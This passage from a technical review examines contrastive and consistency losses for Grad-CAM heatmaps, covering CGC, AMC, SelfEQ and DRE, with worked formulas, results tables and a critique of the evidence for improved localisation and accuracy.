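If every heatmap is identical, all 32 similarities are equal, the positive pair gets a share of 1/32 and the loss is $\ln 32 = 3.47$. At the other extreme, the positive pair matches perfectly and the negatives are as dissimilar as possible. The vectors in ordinary contrastive learning can point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. Heatmaps can't, because Grad-CAM removes negative values, so the lowest possible similarity is 0. The lowest possible loss is therefore

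$$\ln\Big(1+\frac{31}{e^2}\Big)=1.65.$$

The loss can also rise above 3.47, if the transformed image's heatmap resembles the original's less than those of unrelated images do.

Now suppose that all the negatives are equally similar to the query and that the positive pair's similarity is higher by a gap $d$. Then

$$L_i=\ln\big(1+31\,e^{-2d}\big),\qquad d=\tfrac12\ln\frac{31}{e^{L_i}-1}.$$

Applying the second formula to the reported losses gives the last column of the table.

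| Network | Training | CGC loss | Implied similarity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 3.19 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | GC | 3.14 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-18 | CGC | 2.59 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 3.15 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | GC | 3.09 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | CGC | 2.64 | 0.43 |

In reality, some negatives are closer to the query than others. The exponentials give the closest ones extra weight, which raises the loss. The true average gap is therefore at least as large as the one in the table.

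Heatmaps from an ordinary ResNet-50 may thus be only slightly more similar within an image than between images. CGC widens this gap considerably, although its loss of 2.64 is less than halfway from 3.47 to the minimum of 1.65.

The gap can widen without the heatmaps following the image any better. One network could reach a gap of 0.43 with a similarity of 0.93 for positive pairs and 0.50 for negative pairs, and another with 0.63 and 0.20. Both would have the same loss, but the second network's heatmaps would follow a flip or a crop rather poorly. Agreement within an image can even get worse while the loss improves, if the heatmaps of different images diverge faster. Measuring transformation consistency properly requires the similarity of the positive pairs alone, and Akter and colleagues recommend reporting such a direct measure. When Jiao and colleagues later measured how well heatmaps followed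 a flip on a vision transformer, CGC scored 0.13 and the network without it scored 0.14.

### Heatmap collapse without negatives

Pillai and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler way to train for consistency under transformations, which is to drop the negatives and reward only agreement within each positive pair. Removing the negatives from the formula would make the numerator and denominator equal, so the loss would always be zero. They instead penalised the L2 distance between the positive pair's two heatmaps, which is similar to the penalties that Guo and colleagues and Lee and Cho had used.

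The table gives the results for ResNet-50 as percentages. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, on which they repeated the experiment.

| Training | ImageNet, Content Heatmap | ImageNet-100, Content Heatmap | ImageNet-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.77 | 53.60 | 86.40 |
| Agreement only | 39.84 | 38.46 | 81.94 |
| CGC | 71.75 | 72.32 | 84.04 |

Localisation was about 15 points worse with training for agreement alone than with ordinary training. In the example pictures, the heatmap covers the whole image almost evenly, which satisfies the penalty because an even one looks the same after any transformation.

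The classification loss does little to prevent this, because average pooling hides where the evidence lies. The maps

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

both give a logit of 1.5. A network can produce something like the second map because the cells of the last layer take in more than their own patches, so evidence from a dog's head can end up in cells that lie over the grass. This apparently isn't free, as accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by 4.46 points, nearly twice as much as with CGC.

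Agreement penalties do not always have this effect. The equivariance penalty of Yude Wang and colleagues slightly improved their segmentation outlines on its own, although spreading the heat could have helped there, because their metric gives higher scores to outlines that cover the whole object. The strength of the penalty probably matters too. An L2 distance and a contrastive loss have different units, and a weaker L2 penalty might have done less damage. The ablation therefore shows only that an agreement penalty can ruin the heatmaps.

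Agreement alone lowered Content Heatmap by 15 points, while CGC, which adds the negatives, raised it by 17. So the negatives produce the gain in localisation. This fits poorly with the usual explanation that heatmaps land on the object because the network has learned to treat transformed images consistently.

The positive pairs are still necessary. If the loss only pushed the heatmaps of different images apart, the network could place the heat anywhere, as long as the location differed between images. The positive pairs tie the heat to something in the picture that the network can still detect after a flip or a crop. That could be a watermark or a hand instead of a fish, provided that it stays in the frame.

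### How negatives could move heat onto the object

The loss does not use the object's location, so it is not obvious why pushing heatmaps apart should help localisation. Pillai and colleagues explain that the negatives make the network concentrate on the most discriminative part of each object. A simpler explanation for much of the result could be that the negatives make the heatmaps narrower, but this is an inference from the formula, and they did not test it.

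Wide heatmaps overlap by chance. Suppose each heatmap is evenly hot over a share $p$ of the cells, in random places, and zero elsewhere. Two unrelated heatmaps then share on average $p^2$ of all cells, and dividing by the product of their lengths, which is proportional to $p$, leaves an expected cosine similarity of

$$\frac{p^2}{p}=p.$$

The network can lower the loss by narrowing its heatmaps, without learning anything new about where the object is. Heatmaps that cover half the image have an average similarity of 0.5, and those that cover a tenth average 0.1. If the positive pairs match perfectly and every negative has the average similarity, narrowing the heatmaps from a half to a tenth of the image lowers the loss in a batch of 32 from 2.52 to 1.81.

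Narrowing a heatmap can raise Content Heatmap without moving its hottest point. Take an object in the top left cell and a heatmap that becomes more concentrated because every value is squared:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}16&9\\4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The share of the heat on the object rises from 40% to 53%. Shrinking a heatmap towards its peak helps only when the peak is already in the right place. In the GC experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50's peak lay on or near the object in 80% of ImageNet photographs. Shrinking most heatmaps would therefore improve the average score considerably, but it would worsen those whose peaks lie on the background.

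The positive pair limits how narrow the heatmaps can get. If all the heat is in a single cell and that cell is off by one after a crop, the similarity drops from 1 to 0, but a wide heatmap shifted by one cell still overlaps most of its target. The loss is therefore lowest when heatmaps are as narrow as the network can reliably reproduce, which favours distinctive features such as a face or a logo.

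An example picture in the CGC paper fits this account. In a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the ordinary network's heatmap covers the whole bird and the CGC network's covers only the head. Pillai and colleagues reasonably point out that the head distinguishes the species, but it could also be where the ordinary network's heatmap was already hottest. Comparing the area of the heatmaps before and after training would help to distinguish these two explanations, as would sharpening the ordinary network's heatmaps by the same amount and scoring those.

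However, Jiao and colleagues found that the regions supporting a vision transformer's decision grew from 55.01% of the image before CGC training to 59.49% after it. They trained with another gradient-based heatmap instead of Grad-CAM and found these regions with a search that tests parts of the image on the network, so the result does not rule out narrower Grad-CAM heatmaps on a ResNet.

Narrower heatmaps would reflect a real change in the network. In a ResNet with average pooling, a narrower heatmap means that the positive evidence for the class sits in fewer cells of the last layer. But the earlier layers may still gather that evidence from a wide area and then concentrate it, in which case the classifier would depend on as much of the photograph as before.

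### Negatives that should be similar

Contrastive learning has a known problem with false negatives. As *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (2020) describes, researchers usually treat any two different images as a negative pair. Two photographs of the same breed of dog therefore count as negatives, even though their vectors should be similar.

Two images make a good negative pair for heatmaps if their objects are in different positions, whatever the objects are. Two photographs of the same dog breed are good negatives if one dog is on the left and the other on the right. A puma and a camper van that both fill the centre of the frame are a false negative pair because their correct heatmaps are nearly the same, but CGC still penalises the network for this similarity.

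The effect on the loss can be large. Imagine a network whose heatmaps follow every transformation perfectly and lie exactly on the objects. In a batch of 32, let 10 of the 31 negatives have their object in the same place as the query, with a similarity of 1, and let the other 21 have no overlap with it. The loss is

$$\ln\big(1+10+21\,e^{-2}\big)=2.63,$$

almost the same as the 2.64 that Pillai and colleagues report for ResNet-50. This flawless network could lower its loss further only by making its heatmaps less alike, for example by marking the puma's ears and the van's wheels. That may be harmless if those parts are enough to recognise the objects, but it is a different goal from consistency.

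The random transformations reduce the problem because each image gets its own crop and flip, so two centred objects often end up in different places. They can't remove it, because a ResNet's heatmap has only 49 cells before enlargement and a training batch has 256 images. Even if every heatmap shrank to a single cell, many would have to share one. The loss can therefore never reach its theoretical minimum during training, and some pressure to separate the heatmaps always remains.

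*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) describes a related problem with badly chosen negatives. Its method, ContraCAM, draws a heatmap of whatever distinguishes an image from the others in a batch. When all the others showed giraffes, the heatmap of a giraffe photograph moved to the background. Random negatives largely avoided this, and on MS-COCO a batch of four worked almost as well as one of 64 (0.315 versus 0.319 overlap with the true objects). Random sampling helps CGC less, because photographers tend to centre their subjects whatever they are photographing.

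## 2022: what contrastive training did to accuracy and to heatmaps

Pillai and colleagues tested CGC in three settings. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNet, fine-tuned ImageNet networks on four smaller datasets of similar-looking categories, such as bird species, and trained on ImageNet with labels for only 1% of the images. In training from scratch, CGC put much more of the heat on the annotated objects but made the classifiers less accurate. In the other two settings, it made them slightly more accurate.

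### Training from scratch on ImageNet

The table gives accuracy and Content Heatmap (CH) as percentages. The GC networks are those of Pillai and Pirsiavash.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | CH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 69.76 | 54.47 |
| ResNet-18 | GC | 67.74 | 57.73 |
| ResNet-18 | CGC | 66.37 | 65.83 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.13 | 54.77 |
| ResNet-50 | GC | 74.40 | 59.42 |
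| ResNet-50 | CGC | 74.60 | 71.75 |

On ResNet-50, CGC raised CH by 17 points, more than three times as much as GC did, and reduced accuracy slightly less. On ResNet-18, CGC raised CH by 11 points, but accuracy fell by 3.39 points, more than twice the drop on ResNet-50. On the 50,000 validation images, these drops mean about 1,700 more mistakes for ResNet-18 and about 765 more for ResNet-50. Pillai and colleagues call the ResNet-50 drop marginal and accept it in exchange for better explanations. They don't report how much the ImageNet results vary across repeated runs.

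The evaluation command that Pillai and colleagues published enlarges each image to 448 pixels, the width of a GC composite, before computing the heatmap. If they used this setting throughout, the comparison between networks is still fair, but the scores come from finer heatmaps than a user would get at the usual image size.

Insertion AUC, the only result in the paper relevant to faithfulness, rose from 0.486 to 0.522 on ResNet-50. Narrowing the heatmaps by squaring their values, as in the earlier example, can't explain this rise, because the insertion test uses only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels. So either the ranking improved, or the network responds differently to partly restored images.

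The second possibility can affect any comparison of two networks with this test. Suppose the test restores pixels in random order, in four equal steps. One network's probabilities for the class are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and another's are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The areas under the two curves are 0.46 and 0.56, so the second network scores 0.10 better, almost three times the gain from CGC, though neither order contains any information about the image. Running the test in random order on both ResNet-50s would have shown how much of the gain came from the heatmaps.

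Deletion scores would have helped too, but the paper gives none. A network that stays confident when it sees only part of a picture gets a better insertion score but a worse deletion score, whereas a heatmap that ranks pixels better should improve both. Akter and colleagues later found that insertion scores improved and deletion scores worsened on brain scans. Pillai and colleagues released their trained ResNet-50, so other researchers can still run the missing tests on it.

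### A second explanation method

To check whether the improvement was specific to Grad-CAM, Pillai and colleagues also scored the networks with the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop. CH rose by 0.72 points, from 74.78% to 75.50%. They present this as evidence that the better explanations carry over, but the gain under Grad-CAM was 17 points. A larger gain was possible, since about a quarter of the heat still lay outside the annotated boxes.

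The ordinary network's 74.78% is also higher than the CGC network's 71.75% with Grad-CAM. A developer who only wants the heat to fall on the object can therefore keep the ordinary network and switch heatmap methods, without losing accuracy.

The small gain may mean that CGC did not substantially change which parts of a picture the network uses, or that the second method is poor at detecting such changes. In the GC experiments, that method's heatmaps did not even show which of the four pictures in a composite contained the object.

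### Objects in unusual scenes

UnRel is a collection of web photographs of unusual combinations, found with queries such as "person ride giraffe". Pillai and colleagues took the two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and tested them on the 28 UnRel categories that ImageNet also has. CH rose from 51.66% to 74.20%, an even larger gain than on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 40.66% to 38.25%. (The text puts the accuracy loss on both datasets at less than two points, but here it is 2.41.)

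The heatmaps stay on the object even when the surroundings are strange. The accuracy figures indirectly test whether CGC makes a classifier rely less on context. A network that recognises giraffes partly by the savannah should do badly when somebody is riding the giraffe down a street. If CGC had weakened that dependence, its accuracy disadvantage should have been smaller on UnRel than on ImageNet, or turned into an advantage. Instead, it grew from 2.0% fewer correct answers than the ordinary network on ImageNet to 5.9% fewer on UnRel.

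This evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of networks and a one-label classifier is poorly suited to photographs of several objects. Still, it does not support the idea that moving the heat onto the object made the classifier rely less on the background.

### Where the accuracy went

Pillai and colleagues expect that if lambda is too low, cross-entropy will dominate and the heatmaps will hardly improve. If it is too high, they expect the loss to act on noisy heatmaps and damage both accuracy and consistency. They tried six values with ResNet-18 and chose 1.0 as the best compromise.

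| Lambda | Accuracy | CH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.76 | 54.47 |
| 0.01 | 66.97 | 56.18 |
| 0.1 | 66.90 | 61.97 |
| 0.5 | 65.14 | 66.19 |
| 1.0 | 66.37 | 65.83 |
| 2.0 | 65.89 | 52.60 |

Most of the accuracy loss occurs when lambda goes from 0 to 0.01, where accuracy falls by 2.79 points. Multiplying lambda by another hundred lowers it by only 0.60 more. A smooth trade-off would not produce this pattern. At a lambda of 0.01, the difference between the best possible heatmaps and identical ones changes the loss by only 0.02 per image, which is tiny next to the cross-entropy.

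It is unclear whether the losses are summed or averaged. If the code sums the heatmap losses but averages the cross-entropy, the effective weight of the heatmap term is 256 times larger. The heatmaps should then have changed a great deal at 0.01 as well, but CH rose by only 1.71 points.

In the ablation without negatives, training for agreement alone ruined the heatmaps, but Pillai and colleagues report an accuracy of 67.00% for that ResNet-18, almost exactly the same as CGC at a lambda of 0.01. Both networks lost 2.8 points from the baseline, although their heatmaps were very different. This also suggests that much of the drop in accuracy comes from something the two training runs share and the baseline lacks.

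One obvious difference is where the baselines came from. The paper describes them as trained from scratch, but they are very probably public pretrained networks. Their accuracies match those listed in PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, which are 69.758% for ResNet-18 and 76.13% for ResNet-50. Retraining a network from a new random start normally changes its accuracy slightly. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.1 points, a new run would match a given network's accuracy to two decimals at most 4% of the time, and both networks would match in fewer than one case in 500. The published script for the insertion test also accepts "pretrained" in place of a path to a saved network.

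The details of training can change accuracy more than CGC did. PyTorch's newer weights for the same ResNet-50 architecture reach 80.858%. The ResNet-18 baseline that Pillai and Pirsiavash used for GC reached 69.43%, slightly less than the baseline for CGC. Against that GC baseline, CGC's accuracy loss would be 3.06 points instead of 3.39.

A third of a point is too small to explain a jump of 2.8, so there is probably another cause. In the paper's diagram, the cross-entropy uses the query image before augmentation. If the code follows the diagram, the classification loss leaves out the cropped and flipped copies that help an ordinary network generalise. The second pass with transformed images could also disturb the ResNet's running averages, as the composites may have done in GC. Either effect would appear at any lambda above zero.

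The missing control is a network trained with the CGC code, including the second pass, but with the heatmap term multiplied by zero. Such a network might score about 67%. The heatmap loss itself would then lower ResNet-18's accuracy by only about 0.6 points at the chosen lambda, and Pillai and colleagues may have overstated how much their method lowers accuracy. However, CGC also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.36 points on the 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the baseline is very unlikely to be one of these public networks, so the origin of the baselines explains at most part of the drop in accuracy.

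The result at the other end of the table, a lambda of 2.0, is also odd. CH is 52.60%, below the ordinary network's score and 13 points below the score at 1.0. The authors attribute this to a strong loss acting on noisy heatmaps, presumably those from early in training. But accuracy at 2.0 is higher than at 0.5, so the network evidently learned to classify about as well as the others. It may have learned to produce heatmaps that follow the image but lie on something other than the object, which the loss permits. The contrastive loss on validation images would have shown whether this happened, but the paper gives it only for the chosen lambda. The low CH could also be the result of one unlucky run, since each row seems to come from a single network. In either case, a developer who picks a lambda without annotated boxes for checking could end up with worse heatmaps than ordinary training gives.

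These questions have stayed open partly because nobody seems to have independently repeated the ImageNet experiments between 2023 and 2025.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

For the fine-grained datasets, Pillai and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of networks pretrained on ImageNet. These datasets cover birds (CUB-200), aircraft models, car models and flower species. Each result is the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

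| Dataset | Lambda | Ordinary | CGC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 0.25 | 80.09 ± 0.89 | 81.49 ± 0.09 | 1.40 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 0.5 | 83.65 ± 0.15 | 85.72 ± 0.20 | 2.07 |
| Cars-196 | 0.25 | 89.71 ± 0.14 | 90.28 ± 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.5 | 96.09 ± 0.23 | 96.18 ± 0.09 | 0.09 |

The gains on aircraft and cars are much larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on flowers is not. On CUB-200, the three ordinary runs vary so much that the improvement is uncertain. The baseline may also be weak, since Lezi Wang and colleagues had reported 81.70% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on that dataset, slightly more than CGC achieves, although their training setup may have differed.

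Pillai and colleagues then trained on only one, five or ten images per class (1-shot, 5-shot and 10-shot learning). They drew the images at random 20 times, used the same random seed for both methods and tested on the remaining images. Lambda was higher, at 0.6 for aircraft and 0.8 for the rest. Each cell gives the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, followed by that of CGC.

| Dataset | 1-shot | 5-shot | 10-shot |
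|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 13.7 → 15.8 | 51.7 → 55.2 | 66.4 → 68.4 |
| Cars-196 | 6.1 → 6.5 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 61.1 → 63.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 7.7 → 8.0 | 25.7 → 26.9 | 41.4 → 42.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 52.1 → 53.3 | 85.6 → 85.8 | 93.2 → 93.4 |

CGC is ahead in all twelve comparisons, which is the most convincing evidence that it can improve accuracy. Several of the gains are small, though, and the text overstates some of them. It reports a four-point improvement on CUB-200 for both 5-shot and 10-shot learning, but the table gives 3.5 and 2.0. Lambda also differs between datasets, and if the researchers chose it using test accuracy, CGC had an advantage that ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

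Only the bird and car datasets have the boxes needed for CH. The next table uses the same layout.

| Training images per class | CUB-200, CH | Cars-196, CH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.54 → 61.63 | 60.51 → 60.48 |
| 5 | 57.60 → 63.55 | 64.08 → 62.13 |
| 10 | 61.39 → 73.86 | 64.31 → 64.63 |
| All | 63.71 → 71.08 | 65.58 → 69.04 |

CH improved in every bird experiment. For cars, it was unchanged with one image per class, fell by almost two points with five and barely rose with ten. The paper attributes the 1-shot and 5-shot car results to low accuracy, which it says makes the heatmaps noisy and CH less reliable. This explanation doesn't fit the other results very well. The 1-shot bird classifiers were also wrong more than four times out of five, yet their CH rose by six points. With ten images per class, the car classifiers were nearly as accurate as the bird classifiers, but CH rose by 0.3 points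 for cars and by 12.5 for birds.

### Is the loss a regulariser?

A regulariser is a training term that makes a network fit the peculiarities of its training images less closely. Pillai and colleagues use this idea to explain why accuracy fell on ImageNet and rose on the fine-grained datasets. They did not expect a regulariser to improve accuracy on ImageNet because it has so many training images, but a regulariser is useful on a small dataset, where a network can easily memorise the few photographs. They also expect the negatives, which emphasise discriminative parts, to help most when classes look alike, such as two birds that differ in the beak or the wing colour.

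The few-shot results partly support the first half of this explanation. Gains on birds and cars were larger with five images per class than with the full training sets. But on aircraft the gain grew with the amount of data, from 0.3 points with one image per class to 1.2, 1.5 and then 2.07 with the full training set. The comparison is imperfect because the values of lambda differed, but a remedy for scarce data should not work best on the full dataset. The 100-class subset of ImageNet does not fit either, because the accuracy loss was larger there than on ImageNet even though the subset has far fewer images.

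The two groups of experiments differ in their starting weights as well as in the number of images. The ImageNet networks started from random weights, so the loss first acted on meaningless heatmaps. The fine-tuned networks started with features learned from ImageNet and probably had sensible heatmaps from the first step. This difference could explain the pattern of gains and losses about as well as dataset size can. Training on CUB-200 from scratch with CGC, or applying CGC to a network already trained on ImageNet, would distinguish between the two explanations.

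The car results cast doubt on the second half of the explanation. With five images per class, accuracy rose by 2.6 points while CH fell by 1.95. The parts that distinguish one car from another should normally lie on the car, so CH should not have fallen if CGC helped by directing the network to those parts. The loss may have helped for reasons that have little to do with where the heat lies. That had happened before, in the visual question answering experiments with random importance scores and in Guo and colleagues' penalty on label predictions.

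It would therefore have been useful to compare CGC with a regulariser that uses less compute and ignores heatmaps, such as a penalty on differences between the predictions for an image and its transformed copy. Without that comparison, the fine-tuning results are decent evidence that the extra loss helps, but not that it helps by improving the explanations.

### Labels for 1% of ImageNet

To test CGC on unlabelled images, Pillai and colleagues kept the labels for 1% of ImageNet's training images, about 13 per class, and used the remaining images only for the contrastive term. They started from a ResNet-50 that another group had trained without labels, using a method called SwAV. The published command for this experiment uses a lambda of 0.25 and 50 passes through the data.

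Accuracy rose from 54.00% to 55.18%. The share of images with the correct class among the top five guesses rose from 78.69% to 79.12%, a gain of 0.43 points that the authors round up to one. CH rose by only 0.68 points. The authors argue that even a one-point gain in accuracy is notable here, because a classifier with so few labels gives the loss less accurate heatmaps to work with.

However, the baseline never saw the other 99% of the images during this stage of training. The comparison shows that the additional images helped, but not that matching heatmaps is a good way to use them. Lee and Cho's small experiment had included a control with pseudo-labels but no heatmaps, which produced most of their gain.

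### Training cost and stated limitations

Training on two Titan RTX graphics cards took about 100 hours with CGC and 70 without. Pillai and colleagues name the extra computation and memory as the method's main limitation but consider the better explanations worth it. Only training needs these extra resources, since the finished network runs like any other ResNet-50.

They also warn that a network trained this way can still absorb biases from its training data. Some of their example pictures are encouraging. For a tench, a fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera, the ordinary network's heatmap covers both the person and the fish, while the CGC network's covers only the fish. For "volleyball", the heat moves from the players to the ball. Other examples illustrate the bias. For "dogsled", the ordinary network highlights the sled, but the CGC network highlights the dog. In a photograph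 of a Mercedes, the CGC heatmap lies on a Mercedes logo on a building instead of on the car, and in one of a minivan it includes the licence plate.

Pillai and colleagues count the heatmap's focus on the logo as a failure but note that the logo is a valid clue to the make of the car. That seems right, and there is no reason to expect CGC to discourage such a distinctive clue. The heatmap may well be faithful even though it lowers the CH score. Covering the logo and checking whether the answer changes would show whether it is faithful for this picture.

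The last limitation is Grad-CAM itself. The method assumes that Grad-CAM accurately represents the network, but the authors acknowledge in their ethics statement that it can be unreliable and that the evidence for a wrong prediction can look identical to the evidence for a correct one. They chose Grad-CAM partly because it had passed a sanity check published in 2018, which tests whether randomising the network's weights changes the heatmap. Passing this check means that the heatmap depends on what the network has learned. This is less reassuring for CGC, because the training directly rewards the network for producing heatmaps of a certain kind, and a heatmap can depend on the learned weights without marking the evidence that decides the answer.

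## 2022 to 2025: vision-language models, shifted data and rival methods

Visual grounding means finding the part of a picture described by a phrase such as "the woman in the red coat". Models trained to match images with text can do this through Grad-CAM, because the heatmap marks the parts of the picture that support the match. Between 2022 and 2024, two overlapping groups of researchers trained such a model to produce better heatmaps, first with boxes drawn by people and then without them.

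### Grad-CAM for a phrase

Both groups started from ALBEF, a model introduced in *Align before Fuse* (2021). Its image encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each, and its text encoder computes a vector for each word. A multimodal encoder then combines these vectors through cross-attention. For every word, it computes a weight for each patch, which determines how much that patch contributes to the word's new vector. The network outputs a matching score $s$, which is high if the text fits the image.

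For the heatmap, the matching score takes the place of the class score, and the cross-attention weights take the place of the feature maps. Let $C^{t,h}_{ij}$ be the weight that word $t$ gives to the patch in row $i$ and column $j$. The index $h$ is needed because the network computes several sets of weights in parallel, called attention heads. With $N$ combinations of word and head, the heatmap is

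$$g_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{t,h}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial C^{t,h}_{ij}}\Big)\,C^{t,h}_{ij}.$$

Each weight is multiplied by its own gradient, as in the element-wise Grad-CAM that Pillai and Pirsiavash used. Take one word and one head, with

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial C}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&2\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

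The top left patch has the largest attention weight, but nearly all the heat is at the top right, where a small increase in attention would raise the matching score much more.

The gradient matters because later layers may not use the information an attention layer collects. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, 2019) found that models trained to attend to the right image regions still answered questions about pictures from language alone. HINT therefore trains the gradient-based explanation instead.

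*Align before Fuse* (ALBEF) takes the heatmap from the multimodal encoder's third layer, which is specialised in grounding. One of its tests was RefCOCO+, a set of MS-COCO photographs with descriptions that single out one object without location words like "left". ALBEF was not trained on bounding boxes for this task, but its heatmaps picked the right object in 65.89% of cases on test A, which contains people, and 46.25% on test B, which contains other objects. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 36.91% and 33.56%.

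### Attention Mask Consistency

*Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-Based Explanations* (Yang, Kafle and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned ALBEF on phrases whose matching image regions people had marked. Its loss, Attention Mask Consistency (AMC), compares a heatmap with the marked region. GC and CGC compare heatmaps with each other, so AMC is closer to the outline-based losses of 2017 and 2018.

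Let the mask $M$ be 1 in the $n_1$ cells inside the annotated region and 0 in the $n_0$ cells outside. AMC has two parts:

$$L_{mean}=\max\Big(0,\ \frac1{n_0}\sum_{ij}(1-M_{ij})g_{ij}-\frac1{n_1}\sum_{ij}M_{ij}g_{ij}+\Delta_1\Big),$$

$$L_{max}=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{ij}(1-M_{ij})g_{ij}-\max_{ij}M_{ij}g_{ij}+\Delta_2\Big).$$

The mean loss requires the average heat inside the region to exceed the average outside by a margin $\Delta_1$. The max loss requires the same of the hottest cells, with a margin $\Delta_2$. Suppose the object fills the left column, both margins are 0.1, and the heatmap is

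$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.9\\0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average heat is 0.25 inside the region and 0.55 outside, so the mean loss is 0.4. The hottest cell has a value of 0.4 inside and 0.9 outside, so the max loss is 0.6. Each loss falls to zero once the inside value exceeds the outside value by the margin, so the heat does not have to fill the region, as it does under a loss that compares the heat with an outline cell by cell.

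Yang and colleagues add AMC to the usual training objectives for matching images and text. They report Pointing Game accuracy, with the phrase's box as the target. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, their best model scored 86.59%. A model trained only with object boxes scored 86.49%, which was 5.38 points above the best earlier model with the same level of supervision. On RefCOCO+ they report 80.34% for test A and 64.55% for test B. These two figures are not comparable with those in *Align before Fuse*, which used the heatmap to choose among boxes proposed by an object detector.

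The max loss can be zero only if the heatmap would score a hit in the Pointing Game, so AMC trains the model almost directly for the test used to evaluate it. In image classification, this would make the test weak evidence, because the heatmap is supposed to explain a decision and a developer could train it to look right. In grounding, the user asks for a location, so a heatmap on the woman in the red coat is correct however the model found her, and a box is a fair way to check it. Jiao and colleagues object to Grad-CAM losses because two heatmaps can agree while the model's decisions depend on different evidence. This objection matters less in grounding, as does the objection that a classifier may properly recognise a dog by its head. Both matter again if somebody uses the trained heatmap to explain why the model accepted a caption.

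### SelfEQ: one region for a phrase and its paraphrase

*Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations* (He, Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues, 2024) introduced SelfEQ, a method that does not use bounding boxes. SelfEQ addresses the problem that a heatmap can change with the wording of the phrase. For example, a model might find the "sofa" in a picture but miss it when the user writes "settee". Eshghi and colleagues also list this problem as a recurring weakness of explanations for models that take text.

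A large language model writes a paraphrase $p'$ for a training phrase $p$, and SelfEQ penalises the difference between their heatmaps for the same image $x$:

$$L_{sim}=\frac1Z\sum_{ij}\big(g_{ij}(x,p)-g_{ij}(x,p')\big)^2,$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. The picture stays the same, so the heatmaps need no alignment. Two blank heatmaps would satisfy this penalty, so a further term covers the cells where the average of the two heatmaps is above a threshold, and rewards both for being high and even there.

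These loss terms do not depend on which wording gave the right heatmap. If "sofa" marks the sofa and "settee" marks the lamp, moving either heatmap towards the other reduces the penalty equally. The method therefore needs a model that is already right more often than not.

The table gives Pointing Game accuracy in percent. The first row is ALBEF before either method's fine-tuning.

| Model | Annotation for fine-tuning | Flickr30k | RefCOCO+ A | RefCOCO+ B |
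|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | – | 79.38 | 69.35 | 53.77 |
| SelfEQ | Phrases and paraphrases | 84.07 | 75.10 | 55.49 |
| AMC | Boxes | 86.59 | 80.34 | 64.55 |

SelfEQ also gained 7.68 points on ReferIt, another collection of described objects, reaching 67.40%. All of these gains are measured against the model before fine-tuning, so they include any benefit from further training on the phrases themselves.

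Without boxes, SelfEQ achieved about two thirds of AMC's gain on Flickr30k and half of it on test A, but only a sixth on test B. ALBEF's low starting accuracy on test B may explain the smaller gain there. It pointed at the wrong place for nearly half of the descriptions, so the two heatmaps that SelfEQ brings together are probably often both wrong for objects like these.

### Matching heatmaps across data sources

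A classifier can also be used on photographs from a source that was not in its training data. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, tested explanations on such photographs using Terra Incognita, a set of about 11,000 wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four locations. They held out each location in turn for testing and trained on the other three. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, Insertion AUC averaged 0.778 on familiar locations and 0.584 on new ones. In one example, the heatmap at a new location covered tree branches as well as the animal.

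A flip shows where each part of the original should reappear, but two photographs of coyotes from different cameras have no such correspondence. Tang Li and colleagues get around this by blending them. They take two images $x$ and $x'$ of the same class from different sources, mix them pixel by pixel in proportions $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, and compare the heatmap of the blend with a blend of the heatmaps:

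$$L_{heat}=D\big[g(\tau x+(1-\tau)x'),\ \tau g(x)+(1-\tau)g(x')\big].$$

$D$ can be any measure of difference. If one coyote is at the top left, the other is at the bottom right, and $\tau$ is 0.5, then the heatmaps and the target for the blend are

$$g(x)=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad g(x')=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss never compares the two coyotes' heatmaps with each other. A network that recognises the first coyote by a branch beside it can still satisfy the loss if it marks the branch at half strength in the blend. Tang Li and colleagues also draw $\tau$ from a distribution that favours extreme values, so in about two thirds of cases one photograph makes up at least 90% of the mixture.

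Uniform heatmaps would satisfy this loss too, so the full method, Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), also penalises the total heat in each heatmap. Tang Li and colleagues tested it on Terra Incognita and on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections that share five classes. They included CGC in the comparison. The table gives averages over the four held-out sources.

| Training | Terra Incognita, accuracy | Terra Incognita, Insertion AUC | VLCS, accuracy | VLCS, Insertion AUC |
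|---|---|---|---|---|
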